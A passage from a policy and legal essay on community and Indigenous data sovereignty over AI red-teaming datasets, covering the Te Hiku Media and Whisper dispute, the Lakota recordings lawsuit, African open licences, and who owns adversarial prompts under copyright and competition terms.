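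Suppose only certain families may know the words of a mourning song. A developer might offer to train its chatbot never to reproduce the song, and ask for the words so that it can recognise them. The developer would then hold a copy of the song itself. Even a training example containing only a request for the song and a refusal might reveal the song's name and when it is sung.

The developer could train the model on a broader rule instead, such as referring all questions about the people's mourning ceremonies to their cultural office. The model would refuse some harmless questions too. Minority groups often complain about this kind of over-blocking, but here the people themselves could decide whether the protection is worth it.

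The families could also test a model privately and report only whether it failed. They would need a model with published weights running offline on their own computer, because anything typed into an ordinary online chatbot goes to the company that runs it. This report would not tell the developer exactly what to fix, but it could justify adopting the broader rule.

The council may not be entitled to release such knowledge, since the song belongs to the families. The organiser should ask the families to describe in general terms which subjects to avoid, because a detailed list would itself disclose secrets. Contributors will occasionally make mistakes, especially younger ones who were never told what is restricted. A reviewer from the community should therefore read each draft before it leaves the community's computers and delete any that reveal restricted knowledge.

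Relatives could misuse these restrictions to silence a widow who reports that a chatbot advised her to submit to a harmful custom. Article 34 of the Declaration protects Indigenous customs "in accordance with international human rights standards", so the organiser has good reason to accept her complaint. They can usually record what the chatbot told her to do and leave out the details of the ritual.

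It may be too late to protect knowledge that outsiders have already published. *IKTRACE* (Azin, Caudill and colleagues, 2026) used language software to find Indigenous knowledge in 417 publicly available documents about the Canadian Arctic. Inuit partners helped to define the categories and told the researchers that data sovereignty covers their language and how others portray them. The study exposed nothing new because the documents were already public. But the people described in a public document may not have agreed to its publication, and developers may have trained models on it long ago.

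### What labels can and cannot do

Local Contexts, an organisation that works on Indigenous rights in data and collections, provides labels that communities can attach to their material. Communities can use these labels to state, for example, who should get credit, that commercial use is unwelcome, or that the material is sacred. Each community adapts the wording to its own rules. Researchers and institutions can attach a related notice to show that a community has interests in the material, even before the community has written a label.

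Brown and colleagues describe such labels and notices as a practical way to communicate Indigenous authority and expectations. IEEE 2890 deals with the related problem of provenance, the record of where data came from and what has happened to them since. Its drafters designed it as a recommended practice for Indigenous peoples' data. The IEEE, an international engineering association, uses "recommended practice" to mean advice on how to do something well, not a requirement.

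With a label on the 2,000 prompts, a developer could see which people they came from and that the council had agreed only to testing, so it could no longer claim ignorance. A repository could refuse to host copies without the label, and a funder could make proper labelling a condition of its grants. If the label were machine-readable, a program that gathers training data could skip the file automatically. Wilkinson and colleagues similarly wrote that machines should be able to check licence and consent restrictions.

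The label is not enforceable on its own. A developer can program its software to ignore labels, and anyone can copy the prompts into a new file without them. Labels also tend to disappear when someone generates new text from old, as with the artificial conversations based on Amplify's queries, and they do not survive inside a trained model. An organiser that wants to compel compliance needs a contract with each user or a licence, such as the Kaitiakitanga licence that the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media uses for its language data. It can then write the label's conditions into the terms.

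### Positions taken in 2026

Indigenous representatives raised AI at a panel of the UN's Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples in Geneva in July 2026. In a joint statement, Asia Indigenous Peoples Caucus' *EMRIP19* (2026), Alexyss McClellan-Ufugusuku told the panel that others were already scraping and compiling Indigenous languages, oral histories, faces and community data without free, prior and informed consent (FPIC).

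The Sámi Parliament put more emphasis on participation. According to a United Nations transcript, it told the Expert Mechanism that Norway should include the Sámi in its national AI initiative so that new language models reflect Sámi realities. It also wanted European rules to protect Indigenous rights without becoming "restrictive barriers", and pointed out that a Sámi AI laboratory had built vital tools on limited funding. These positions are compatible, because a people may want good models in its language and still object when a company takes the language without asking. An organiser should therefore not assume that a demand for control is a refusal to take part.

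In 2025, the UN's Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues called for the meaningful inclusion of Indigenous peoples in developing and governing AI, according to a United Nations summary. Gio Lugo Miole and Jonghwi Park of the United Nations University made more specific proposals in a September 2026 opinion piece for the UN magazine *UN Chronicle* (United Nations, 2026). They want consent to cover the whole life of an AI system, including evaluation and revision, and want Indigenous people on the bodies that set standards and audit systems. They also say that some knowledge should not be digitised at all. These are their own views, not UN policy.

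UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, has worked with Microsoft and The GovLab, a data governance group, on Indigenous data commons, which are shared data collections that Indigenous communities govern themselves. The three organisations launched an incubator for these commons, as The Living Library's *New Commons Incubator Launches to Support Indigenous-Led Language and Cultural Data Commons* reports. It attracted 180 applications from Indigenous-led teams in more than 50 countries. The GovLab (2026) later announced that it would host a working lunch on Indigenous data commons with UNESCO and Microsoft in New York on 22 September. It planned to invite 15 to 20 Indigenous data experts and current or potential partners to discuss what expertise and funding Indigenous-led teams need.

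That is good evidence that many teams want support, but not that they would accept any funder's terms. Microsoft develops AI, so it has an interest in language data. A community that joins such a programme should settle in advance whether the funders get access to its data, and should be able to refuse without losing the funding.

### Does the argument extend to other communities?

On the stricter view, only political communities have data sovereignty. In 2022 Carroll and colleagues wrote that American Indian and Alaska Native populations are not simply ethnic or racial groups, since tribes are political bodies with citizens. They call this political status the foundation of Indigenous data sovereignty. Azin and colleagues similarly distinguish rights holders, who have authority to decide, from stakeholders, who only have an interest in the decision. By this standard, Hindi speakers and gay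 people in South Korea can expect an organiser to listen to them, but they have no sovereign authority over the data.

Others see wider uses for the principles. UK Data Service's *CARE data principles* describes them as guiding the governance of data about Indigenous and marginalised communities. Carroll and colleagues themselves want institutions to adopt CARE to show respect for marginalised and underserved populations generally. The argument for wider use is that outsiders can exploit or stigmatise a group whether or not it has a government, and that a group without one may need even more protection because it has nobody to negotiate for it.

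Each side is right about different parts of CARE. Without a tribal council, an organiser can still share benefits with queer Hindi speakers, report to them on how developers use a list of slurs, and let them judge what counts as harm. Authority to control is different, because someone has to exercise it. An organiser who picks a friendly charity and calls the result "data sovereignty" gives the charity a power that nobody granted it, and makes the term less useful to peoples who have a real claim.

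The US government recognises more than 570 tribes, but Native Hawaiians and many other Indigenous peoples lack that status, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that these peoples face different obstacles in exercising their rights. Rights over data should not depend on state recognition, because a government could then remove a people's rights by declining to recognise them. Under Article 33 of the Declaration, Indigenous peoples determine their own identity and membership. When recognition is in dispute, an organiser should start with the representatives the people themselves accept, and look for evidence of that acceptance.

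A community that is not a people could still create a body with limited authority. The contributors to a slur list could form an association, elect a committee and give their prompts to the organiser on the condition that the committee approves each new user of the data. The committee's power would come from the contributors' agreement, so it would cover only their dataset. The committee could refuse a developer who asked for the list, but it could not speak for all queer Hindi speakers or stop another organiser from compiling a similar one.

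## Disputes over language data

The council in the worked example could set its terms before anyone wrote a prompt, but speakers of Māori, Lakota and several African languages have more often had to argue about recordings and texts that somebody had already collected. Their disputes give some idea of how one over a safety dataset might go, although speech differs from adversarial prompts in important ways.

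### Te Hiku Media and Whisper

Te Hiku Media is a tribal radio station in Kaitāia, in the far north of New Zealand. Since the 1990s it has broadcast interviews with elders who are native speakers of Māori, mainly so that listeners can hear how they speak. By 2017 it had digitised thousands of hours of recordings, according to Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak*, but transcribing them by hand was slow and expensive. The station decided to build software for the job and asked the community for help. Duncan, Leoni and colleagues, who all work at Te Hiku, report in *Fit for our purpose, not yours* that a crowdsourcing campaign produced nearly 400 hours of labelled speech. They say that data sovereignty obliges them to use data collected with proper permission.

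Te Hiku turned down several companies that wanted to commercialise the data. Its chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, explained why in Context's *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns their languages*. He thought the communities that supplied the data should decide how it is used, and that "it is up to Māori to decide whether Siri should speak Māori".

In September 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a model that transcribes speech in dozens of languages and translates it into English. OpenAI had trained it on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, including 1,381 hours of Māori, more than three times as much as Te Hiku's campaign had collected. Members of Te Hiku's team objected in a post titled *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023). Their main questions, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2023), were where OpenAI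 got its Indigenous data, who gave it access, and who gave it the right to build something from the data and release the result as open source. OpenAI did not respond to Context's request for comment.

OpenAI had a reasonable case for releasing Whisper. It said it wanted to provide a foundation for useful applications and further research, and anyone could download the model free. There is also plenty of demand for Māori tools. Duncan and colleagues estimate that 190,000 people can hold a conversation in the language, and the government wants a million basic speakers by 2040. Jones himself said that generative AI could help to revive Indigenous languages, but he was concerned that an outside organisation had released a Māori speech model and that companies were scraping data with little regard for bias or intellectual property.

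He also thought the results were poor, telling Scoop (2024) that tools from OpenAI and Google pronounced Māori so badly that no proficient speaker could have been involved. Duncan and colleagues found similar faults in FLEURS, a widely used benchmark for speech models. Its Māori section appeared to have only four speakers, two of whom pronounced the language poorly, and its only mentions of Māori people concerned their arrival in New Zealand about 800 years ago. Te Hiku builds rival tools, so it is not neutral, but other Māori speakers can easily check complaints about grammar and pronunciation. Such errors matter more in a language that many people are learning as adults, because learners may copy them.

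It is less clear who could have given OpenAI permission. Te Hiku is one station in one region, and its refusal covered only its own archive. The Māori ethicist Karaitiana Taiuru told Context that Indigenous peoples without sovereignty over their data would "simply be re-colonised". But in a blog post about Te Hiku's criticism of Lionbridge, a translation company, Taiuru called Māori "perhaps the biggest culprit" in commercialising their own language. One example was an online dictionary that charges its users. Taiuru complained that nobody speaks out about such commercialisation until someone threatens a Māori-owned business.

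OpenAI would therefore have struggled to find one body that could agree on behalf of all Māori, but it could still have consulted some of them. A speech research group described in the University of Auckland's *Hey, Siri* (2022) works closely with Māori experts and speakers, though its members admit they do not yet know whether their approach will succeed.

The dispute has changed little. A user of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, proposed working with Māori to clarify how developers may use their data, and retraining Whisper without the language. The reply, in Hugging Face's *Māori language governance & removal*, noted that the user had posted on the page for an English-only version and said where to find the multilingual one. Retraining would not affect copies people had already downloaded, and it would take a free tool away from any Māori speakers who like it. Te Hiku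 still controls its own archive, but not Māori speech elsewhere on the web.

### The Lakota recordings

In 2005 Jan Ullrich, a co-founder of the Lakota Language Consortium, began working with Delores Taken Alive, a fluent speaker and elder on the Standing Rock Reservation in North and South Dakota. She and other elders helped the consortium make a dictionary. Marks Gray's *Is there a space for communal ownership in U.S. copyright law?* puts the number of Lakota speakers at under 2,000, and the Standing Rock Sioux Tribe at first welcomed the work as a way to revive the language. Schafer (2024) describes the later dispute between the tribe and the consortium in *Standing Rock to sue to gain Lakota language materials*.

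The speakers had signed broad releases. One from July 2007, quoted in the Lakota Language Consortium's *Motion to Dismiss* (2026), gives the consortium "unrestricted permission to copyright and/or use, and/or publish" recordings of a speaker named Lyle Noisy Hawk. It covers all current and future formats, distorted versions and any other lawful purpose. Nine more releases use the same wording, which would probably cover training a speech model, a use few speakers could have had in mind in 2007. The tribe alleges that elders received up to $50 an hour in exchange for exclusive publishing rights.

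When Delores Taken Alive died in 2020, her grandson Ray Taken Alive, a Lakota teacher, asked the consortium for recordings of her. According to Ray, Ullrich said he could not share them without a grant. Ray began posting his own lessons on Facebook, based on what his grandmother had taught him, and received a copyright infringement notice. The consortium has repeatedly said that it has not copyrighted the language itself, according to *Speaking Authorship*, a law review article. That is correct, but the consortium had registered copyright in its recordings and teaching materials in its own name alone, so tribal members needed its permission to use recordings of their own relatives.

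The tribal council banned the consortium and its two founders from the reservation in May 2022. That October, the consortium sent the tribe 12 recordings, with a permanent free licence to use them. In March 2023 the founders and the consortium's executive director filed a complaint accusing Taken Alive and his wife of a malicious campaign to defame them, which put the couple's teaching licences at risk. South Dakota's education board ruled for the couple that June. In October 2024 the council resolved to sue for all recordings of its citizens and any works derived from them.

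The tribe brought the case in its own court. It alleges breach of contract in six counts and violations of its 2015 Cultural Resource Code in a seventh. The code forbids the sale of cultural resources on the reservation, and its definition of these resources "may include" intangible ones that represent the language and oral history. In May 2026 the consortium asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the contract claims had missed a six-year deadline and that the code did not apply to anything done before 2015.

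The consortium's remaining argument concerns the rights of individual speakers. According to mctlaw's *Lakota Language Consortium Asks Court to Throw Out Standing Rock Lawsuit*, a summary by the consortium's lawyers, the speakers took part voluntarily and were paid or offered payment. The consortium argues that, under the tribe's reading of the code, members would need the council's permission to sell a written version of a traditional story or to dub a film into Lakota.

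This is a serious worry, for much the same reason that village elders should not be able to stop a widow from describing her own life. But the consortium wants the code to cover only recordings and other works that the tribe already owns by other means, which would give the tribe hardly any protection against outsiders who collect its language from individual members. A better rule might treat a member who sells a story differently from an organisation that records many elders and registers the copyright for itself.

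Lakota people disagree among themselves about the consortium. Most of its board members are Native. When the radio programme Native America Calling discussed the ban, its guests included a Standing Rock Sioux member of the consortium's board and a Standing Rock Sioux co-author of the resolution that imposed the ban. Nine tribes wrote in support of the Taken Alives, but the Oglala Sioux Tribe, which has supported the consortium in the past, did not. Three schools on its reservation work with the consortium. Some of the disagreement is about the language itself. Cala (2024) reported in *In Lakota Nation, people are asking* that some want a standard form of Lakota that is easier to learn, while others want to keep the many ways of writing and speaking it.

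The consortium's website had promised that the tribes would permanently own all the data, but the licence of October 2022 lets the tribe use the 12 recordings, not own them. *Speaking Authorship* proposes that American law should presume a tribe to be joint author of any language materials that a non-Indigenous person makes about its language. The tribe and the consortium would then share the copyright. Ray Taken Alive might still have to ask for his grandmother's recordings, but his own council would probably be easier to persuade than the consortium.

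Some institutions return recordings without a lawsuit. Indiana University is working with Nakota communities to give back recordings from its archives, as BigEagle (2026) reports in *Nakota communities reclaim audio recordings housed at Indiana University*.

### African researchers and CC0

Researchers who build datasets in African languages often depend on outside grants, and funders commonly want the data to be open so that nobody has to pay for it twice. The most open option is CC0, a Creative Commons legal tool for giving up one's rights in a dataset as far as the law allows. Anyone may then use the data without giving credit or paying.

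Okorie and Omino (2025) argue in *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets* that it is unjust for CC0 and other standard open licences to give every user the same permission, because users are unequal. A company in a rich country has the computers, staff and money to profit from the data quickly, and a small African firm often does not. Okorie and Omino have drafted a licence, NOODL, which sets different terms for different users.

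Melissa Omino directs a technology law centre at Strathmore University in Kenya and sits on the board of Creative Commons. At a June 2025 panel, summarised in Digital Watch's *WS #323 New Data Governance Models for African Nlp Ecosystems* (2025), she said that "ownership and consent are two completely different things" and distinguished language communities, who preserve a language, from data communities, who build datasets in it.

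Her article with Okorie includes stories that draw on real experiences, and one of them illustrates the distinction. Kelebogile makes videos in Setswana about indigenous plants. She lives in Cape Town, where she seldom hears the language, so her aunt and her aunt's church group send her voice notes with the plants' names. The church group belongs to the language community. A researcher who turned such voice notes into a dataset would belong to the data community and would normally choose the licence. The church group might have agreed to the recording without having any say in whether to make it available to everyone.

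The same story also supports releasing data widely. Kelebogile's laptop keeps changing her Setswana words into English ones, and she would presumably be glad if any company fixed this, whether or not it paid for the data. Open licences also make datasets easier to combine and are simpler for small firms that cannot afford a lawyer. Okorie and Omino acknowledge that under restrictive licences, users cannot always tell what counts as "non-commercial", and owners find it hard to enforce the terms or prove damages. Restrictions may therefore deter cautious small users more than a large company that expects nobody to sue.

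Some prominent African projects have used licences more restrictive than CC0. Okorie and Omino describe four projects from Masakhane, a network of African language researchers. Three released their work under a licence that requires credit, and the fourth also required anyone who adapted the data to share the result on similar terms. These conditions give researchers recognition but do not give speakers payment or a say in decisions about the data.

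Deshni Govender, a South African lawyer on the 2025 panel, pointed out that people also exploit language data within their own countries, under the guise of open collaboration. A rule aimed only at foreign companies would not cover this. Viola Ochola, a Kenyan lawyer and official, wanted the law to guarantee community ownership. That does not settle who would exercise ownership for a language like Setswana, whose speakers live in several countries and have no common council.

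### How far the comparison with red teaming goes

Red-teaming organisers could repeat the problems of the Lakota releases. A contributor who agrees today to "any lawful purpose" may not foresee how developers will use the prompts any better than Noisy Hawk could in 2007. Contributors who want to reuse their own prompts could also have to ask an organisation in another state for permission, as Ray Taken Alive did. Organisers can easily prevent this second problem by giving contributors a copy of their work and a written right to use it.

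Omino's distinction also applies here, since contributors from the valley would help build the dataset while the other residents maintain the custom of the white broom.

But a safety dataset, unlike a speech corpus, records what hurts people. A stranger who hears Kelebogile's aunt name a plant learns only how to pronounce it, whereas the record about the broom could be used against a family. The case for CC0 is therefore much weaker for adversarial prompts. Releasing them openly would still help small developers test their models, but it would also help attackers. Some language data raise the same problem. NaijaNLP, one of the Masakhane projects, produced a lexicon of hate speech and released its work under the licence that requires credit. That requirement is unlikely to deter someone who wants to use the lexicon for harassment.

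The communities may also want opposite things from whoever holds the data. Taken Alive complained that he could not get access to the recordings, because they contained words and a voice that he had lost. People in the valley already know what white broom means, and their main concern would be who else finds out. Restricting access harmed his family, but it could protect the valley if people from the valley help decide who gets access.

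Refusal is probably more effective in red teaming. OpenAI found 1,381 hours of Māori speech on the web without Te Hiku's help, but a developer is unlikely to find an explanation of the broom there and would need someone from the valley to provide one. Refusal is less effective for slurs, because people post them online every day.

Language recordings also hold their value longer than adversarial prompts. Te Hiku's benchmark includes four native speakers born before 1930, and recordings like these become more valuable as the last people of that generation die. A community still benefits if an archive returns them after decades, but returning adversarial prompts after ten years would do much less for the people who wrote them.

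## Who owns an adversarial prompt

The Lakota dispute arose largely because the consortium held the copyright in the elders' recordings. Copyright may not protect an adversarial prompt at all. It applies differently to each part of the white broom record, and it generally does not cover the custom that makes the record useful. Organisers therefore settle most questions of ownership by contract, sometimes with terms written for another purpose.

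### What copyright covers in a single record

Copyright arises automatically when a person writes something original. It covers only the wording, so anyone may reuse the idea. Courts generally apply the law of the country where the copying happens, so copying the same prompt could be illegal in Germany and legal in the United States.

US regulations exclude "words and short phrases such as names, titles, and slogans" from copyright, along with ideas and methods, according to eCFR's *Material not subject to copyright*. The valley's prompt, which asks what neighbours might bring to a house with a new baby, is longer than a slogan, but there are only a few natural ways to ask it, and American courts seldom protect wording in such cases. The European Union's Court of Justice has been more open to protecting short texts. Its 2009 *Infopaq* judgment held that eleven words from a newspaper article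 could qualify for protection if they expressed the author's own intellectual creation. The contributor would still have to point to some creative choice in the wording.

A long role play with invented characters would probably qualify for copyright in both places. By GSMA's count, role play was the most common technique in the African challenge, used in 12.9% of the final attacks. Copyright is therefore more likely to protect elaborate attacks, many of which would work in any culture, than the plain questions that expose a local taboo.

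Copyright also favours whoever chose the words. A contributor to Tattle's workshops who only described an incident, and left others to turn it into a prompt, would usually have no copyright, however essential the story was. A translation can have its own copyright, so a later user of the African challenge's bilingual entries might need permission from two people for one attack.

The model's response is harder to own, at least in the United States. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Inside the Copyright Office's Report, Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025), copyright can cover AI output only where a human author has determined enough of its expression, and supplying prompts alone is not enough. A contributor could still claim any of their own writing that reappears in the response. The machine cannot be the author either. *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence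 authorship claim for artwork copyright* (Bomboy, 2026) reports that the court declined in March 2026 to hear a computer scientist's appeal over a picture his AI system had made. These limits apply to output and do not prevent a long, original prompt from having its own copyright.

Some other countries give more scope for owning a model's output. When a computer generates a work without a human author, British law treats the person who made the necessary arrangements as the author, and Indian law names the person who caused the work to be created. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court recognised copyright in an AI image because of the user's choice of prompts and settings. A contributor in Karnataka might therefore own an insulting response that their prompt produced, although the developer could argue that its own work on the model caused it. Ownership matters even for a response that few people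 in the valley would want to own, such as the advice to put white broom beside a cradle, because anyone who wants to republish it needs to know whom to ask.

A label such as "cultural insult" is too short for copyright. The explanation is more likely to qualify, because there are many ways to describe the broom and the graves. But a developer who has read it can describe the custom in new words without anyone's permission.

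### The compiled dataset

An organiser can have a separate copyright in a dataset if it chose or arranged the contents with some creativity, but that copyright does not cover the prompts themselves. In American law, effort alone does not create copyright, and in 1991 the Supreme Court refused to protect an alphabetical telephone directory for this reason.

The African benchmark is a difficult case because software did much of the selecting. According to meganomaly, who announced the results for Zindi, the judges included two language models, Aya Expanse and Qwen 2.5, with a third, Claude Sonnet, as the tie-breaker. The system also picked each participant's strongest submission automatically. Designing a scheme to find valid, reproducible attacks looks more like quality control than authorship, though the people who chose what it rewarded could argue that the selection was theirs. Tattle's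 staff, who reviewed the Hindi prompts themselves, would probably have a stronger claim.

The European Union gives database makers a second right, which protects investment rather than creativity. Someone who has invested substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents can stop others from extracting or reusing a substantial part of them for 15 years. In 2004 the Court of Justice narrowed this right in a case about British horse racing, holding that money spent on creating data does not count. An organiser that pays people to write new prompts may be creating data, while one that gathers existing slurs from websites is obtaining it. The right is limited to makers based in the EU. Britain has its own version of the right, and the United States has none.

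None of this helps contributors much. The database right goes to whoever took the initiative and the financial risk, nearly always the organiser.

### The custom behind the prompt

Copyright has no place for the rule about white broom, which has no known author and is probably older than any copyright term.

Some countries have passed laws to fill this gap. A Kenyan act of 2016 gives communities rights in their traditional knowledge and cultural expressions, and requires users to get their prior informed consent. Ghana's Copyright Act of 2005 covers folklore but vests the rights in the President, in trust for the people of Ghana. It is doubtful whether the Ga rule against fishing on Tuesdays would count as folklore. If it did, a developer might have to apply to a national board, and the Ga would have no veto. Such laws also apply only within the country's borders, so they are unlikely to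 reach a company that trains its model in California.

In May 2024, members of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency, adopted a treaty on genetic resources and associated traditional knowledge. It has limited relevance to adversarial prompts because it covers only patent applications for inventions based on such resources or knowledge. If an invention is based on a genetic resource, such as a plant, the applicant must disclose the country it came from. If it is based on associated traditional knowledge, the applicant must name the Indigenous people or local community that provided it. Applicants who do not know these facts must name the source they used, or declare that they do not know it. The treaty needs fifteen parties before it takes effect. Each party chooses its own penalties for failing to disclose, but generally cannot cancel a patent for that alone unless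 there was fraud.

Suppose a company patents a dengue drug made from papaya leaves, the remedy in one of the Samiksha questions. If the company had based the drug on a particular people's knowledge, it would have to name them. An organiser that puts the same question in a safety dataset has no such duty, because it is not applying for a patent. Even a patent on a safety filter trained with the white broom record would almost certainly fall outside the treaty. The record mentions a plant, but the filter does not depend on the plant's properties or on anyone's knowledge of how to use them.

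The treaty also requires only disclosure, so it would not give the valley a right to refuse or a share of the income. WIPO's members have spent many years negotiating separate texts on traditional knowledge and cultural expressions, and those texts could come closer to covering a taboo.

### Zindi's rules for the African challenge

Organisers can avoid many of these doubts with a contract, which can cover things that copyright does not, such as the fact that a chatbot recommends funeral flowers for a baby. But a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. MLCommons, for instance, can hold its suppliers to their agreement that it owns every *AILuminate* prompt, but it may have no claim against a stranger who copies a short one.

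Zindi wrote its rules for software competitions, in which entrants receive a dataset and submit code that makes predictions. Entrants in the African challenge submitted data instead of code, so who owns their attacks depends on clauses written for a different kind of submission.

One clause lets entrants "access, use and share challenge data" for any purpose, including commercial use, under CC BY-SA 4.0, an open licence that requires credit and sharing on the same terms. In an ordinary competition, "challenge data" would mean the data that Zindi provides, which here was lists of attack types and risk categories and a sample submission. Read literally, the clause covers only those files, not the 42,329 attacks. A broader reading that includes the attacks is also natural, since Zindi told entrants that they would contribute to a dataset. But the clause gives entrants permission to use data,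 and it does not clearly make them license their own work to anyone else.

Other clauses treat entrants differently depending on where they finished:

- Those in the first three places must submit their "winning solution code", and by doing so assign the worldwide copyright in the winning solution to Zindi.
- Those in fourth and fifth place also won prizes. The challenge rules do not make them assign anything. But under Zindi's *Terms of Use*, anyone whose solution wins a prize assigns the copyright to Zindi or to the competition's host.
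- Everyone else probably keeps whatever copyright they had. Zindi treats "User Content" as non-proprietary and takes a royalty-free licence to use it for any purpose, including translating it and passing it on. This applies to attacks only if they count as User Content, a category that Zindi introduces with forums, message boards and user profiles.

It is unclear whether a text file of prompts is "solution code". Zindi could argue that the file won the prize and that the assignment covers the whole "winning solution". An entrant could reply that the surrounding rules make sense only for software. The top ten have 48 hours to hand over their code, which must produce the same score when Zindi reruns it and may use only open-source packages. Courts in many countries interpret unclear standard terms against the party that wrote them, which would favour the entrant.

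The position of the fourth and fifth prizewinners is no clearer. Zindi's *Full rules, competitions terms, and submission guidelines* gives the competition page priority over the general competition rules, but that clause does not mention the Terms of Use, which require competition rules to comply with them.

Prizewinners also waive their moral rights in the winning code, including the right to be named as its author. This is harsh if the prompts are drawn from someone's own life. The Terms of Use also forbid hateful, racist, harmful or bot-created content, although the challenge asked for harmful responses from language models. Zindi is unlikely to enforce those bans against people who did what it asked. The governing law, Mauritius, is still in square brackets, apparently because the template was never completed.

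These gaps matter more now that others can use the benchmark. tech.africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages* says it has been public since 29 July 2026, and GSMA's announcement names neither an owner nor a licence. If an ordinary entrant objected, Zindi would probably rely on its broad licence and might well succeed. But a later user still cannot tell from these documents whether the rights belong to Zindi, the host, the 307 contributors or some combination of them.

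Incomplete paperwork is common in African language data. In *Copyright Compliance and Licensing Patterns in African NLP Datasets*, Kolobe and Monyebodi (2026) scored 249 projects on criteria such as copyright status and clarity of licensing, and rated 144 a medium legal risk.

### Other organisers' terms

GSMA's earlier red-team event for the telecom industry did even less to settle ownership. Between 80 and 100 people were to attack several models in Barcelona, according to MWC Barcelona's *Gen AI Red Team Challenge*. The participation agreement, GSMA's *Gen AI Red Team Challenge* (2025), covers the process, the scoring and the grounds for disqualification, but has no clause on who owns the prompts or may reuse them. Participants would therefore keep any copyright they had in their prompts. By entering, they presumably allowed GSMA to show the prompts to the judges, but it is much less certain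 that they allowed it to build a dataset from them.

Under GSMA's (2025) agreement for organisations that join its other activities, information remains the property of whoever disclosed it and nobody gets an implied licence, although GSMA's separate intellectual-property regulations also apply. Companies with lawyers expect such a clause, and individual red teamers could benefit from one just as much.

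Bug bounties, in which companies reward outsiders for reporting flaws, have clearer but harsher terms. Under Bugcrowd's *Standard Disclosure Terms*, researchers assign all their "Testing Results" to Bugcrowd, which runs bounties for other companies. They grant it a perpetual, exclusive licence to any rights that cannot legally be transferred. Each submission is confidential to the company whose product they tested, unless that company's own terms provide otherwise. "Testing Results" means information about vulnerabilities, so the terms also cover ideas that copyright does not protect.

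Researchers must also confirm that they have all necessary approvals from third parties, including their employers. A community could argue that its approval was necessary too, but it would first need a legal right that the researcher had to respect.

OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for AI safety problems in March. FoxxeLabs' *OpenAI Launches First AI Safety Bug Bounty Program Targeting Model Abuse* reports that Bugcrowd is a partner. If so, Bugcrowd's standard terms may apply wherever OpenAI has not replaced them. The white broom failure might not qualify for a reward, because the bounty excludes general content policy breaches, such as rude language, that have no demonstrable effect on safety or abuse.

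OpenAI runs private campaigns for some other attacks. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which became an ongoing programme in July, places all prompts, responses, findings and communications under a non-disclosure agreement. Such an agreement need not transfer ownership, so a participant could own a prompt and still be forbidden to show it to anyone. This secrecy is sensible for attacks that might extract dangerous biological information. For the valley, it would keep the custom from hostile strangers but also prevent the contributor from warning neighbours about the chatbot.

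A softer approach is to take a licence and leave ownership with the contributor. AIcrowd, another competition platform, does this in its *Terms of Use*, unless a particular challenge has different rules. But the licence is perpetual, irrevocable and transferable, and AIcrowd can extend it to a challenge's organiser. Contributors can keep using their own work, which Bugcrowd's researchers can't count on, but they have almost no control over what others do with it.

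Partnerships with universities, like those behind PLACES, add another party. A university can transfer only the rights it holds, and many universities let students keep the copyright in what they write. In that case, an organiser that wants to own the students' prompts would need an agreement with each student as well as the contract with the university.

### Why communities rarely appear as owners

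None of these terms makes a community the owner of a prompt. Copyright in a prompt first belongs to the people who wrote it, and they can transfer by contract only the rights they hold. The other residents of the valley did not write the prompts or sign a contract, so they cannot grant a licence or sue when someone breaks its terms.

Courts have occasionally given a community some standing. In *Bulun Bulun v R & T Textiles* (1998), an Aboriginal artist and a representative of his people, the Ganalbingu, sued a company that had copied his painting of a sacred waterhole onto fabric. Australia's Federal Court rejected the claim that the Ganalbingu shared ownership of the copyright. But it held that the artist owed them a duty to act against people who copied the painting, and not to exploit it himself in ways contrary to their law. If he had failed to act against copying, they might have been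 able to do so themselves. The duty rested on evidence that he had used ritual knowledge with his people's permission, so it may not extend to someone who reports an everyday custom to a red-teaming project.

Organisers do not have to wait for the courts. In England and many other places, a contract can give rights to people who never agreed to it, though it cannot impose duties on them. An organiser could promise contributors not to publish their explanations, and give a valley association the right to enforce that promise. The clause would be easy to write, and would give the association a legal claim without making it the owner of anything.

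### Three remedies compared

Suppose contributors from the valley have written 500 records and a developer wants to train a chatbot on them. Most of the contributors agree, but the valley's association objects.

Joint ownership would make the association and the contributors co-owners of the copyright, but its effect depends heavily on the country. In the United States, any co-owner can normally grant a non-exclusive licence without asking the others, as long as they share the profits. One willing contributor could therefore license their own records to the developer, and the association would share the profits but couldn't block the deal. In Britain, all the co-owners must agree, so the association could block the deal, and so could any contributor for the records they wrote. The co-owners can change these defaults by contract. The US default is also a problem for the joint-authorship proposal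 in *Speaking Authorship*, because the Lakota consortium could go on licensing its recordings without the tribe's consent unless the parties agreed otherwise.

Contributors could assign their copyright to a community association, which would then decide for all of them. It could refuse the developer and sue anyone who copied the records. It should grant contributors a licence back so that they can reuse their own words without asking permission. Assignment works best when members already accept the association's authority. Otherwise, contributors may hand their work to a few committee members who disagree with them. The association would also own only some sentences about white broom, so it could not stop the developer from restating the custom.

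Under stewardship without ownership, contributors keep their copyright and a steward holds the file under written conditions, which could require the association's approval for training. This does not depend on anyone owning the custom. A developer has to accept the steward's conditions to get the records, even if half the prompts are too short for copyright. However, someone who finds a leaked copy has not agreed to those conditions. A steward can also run out of money or come under pressure from a sponsor, so the conditions should name a successor and allow the association to enforce them.

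Stewardship is probably the best of the three for the valley, because most of what it wants to protect is knowledge that copyright does not cover. Contributors could also authorise the steward to act against the copying of any prompts that copyright does cover. A people with its own governing council has more reason to choose assignment, since the council already has authority over the people's common affairs and will probably outlast the project.

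## Licences for community safety datasets

Whether the valley's contributors keep their copyright or assign it to an association, someone has to tell developers what they may do with the 500 records. Organisers usually attach a standard licence, which saves them from negotiating with every user. But the lawyers who wrote these licences were mostly thinking of software, articles and photographs, and had little reason to worry about people using the material to hurt someone.

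### What a licence can do

Okorie and Omino quote a seventeenth-century English judge, who wrote that a licence "only makes an action lawful, which without it had been unlawful". A developer that could lawfully use a record anyway does not need a licence and can ignore its conditions. This is probably true of prompts too short for copyright, and of the custom about white broom.

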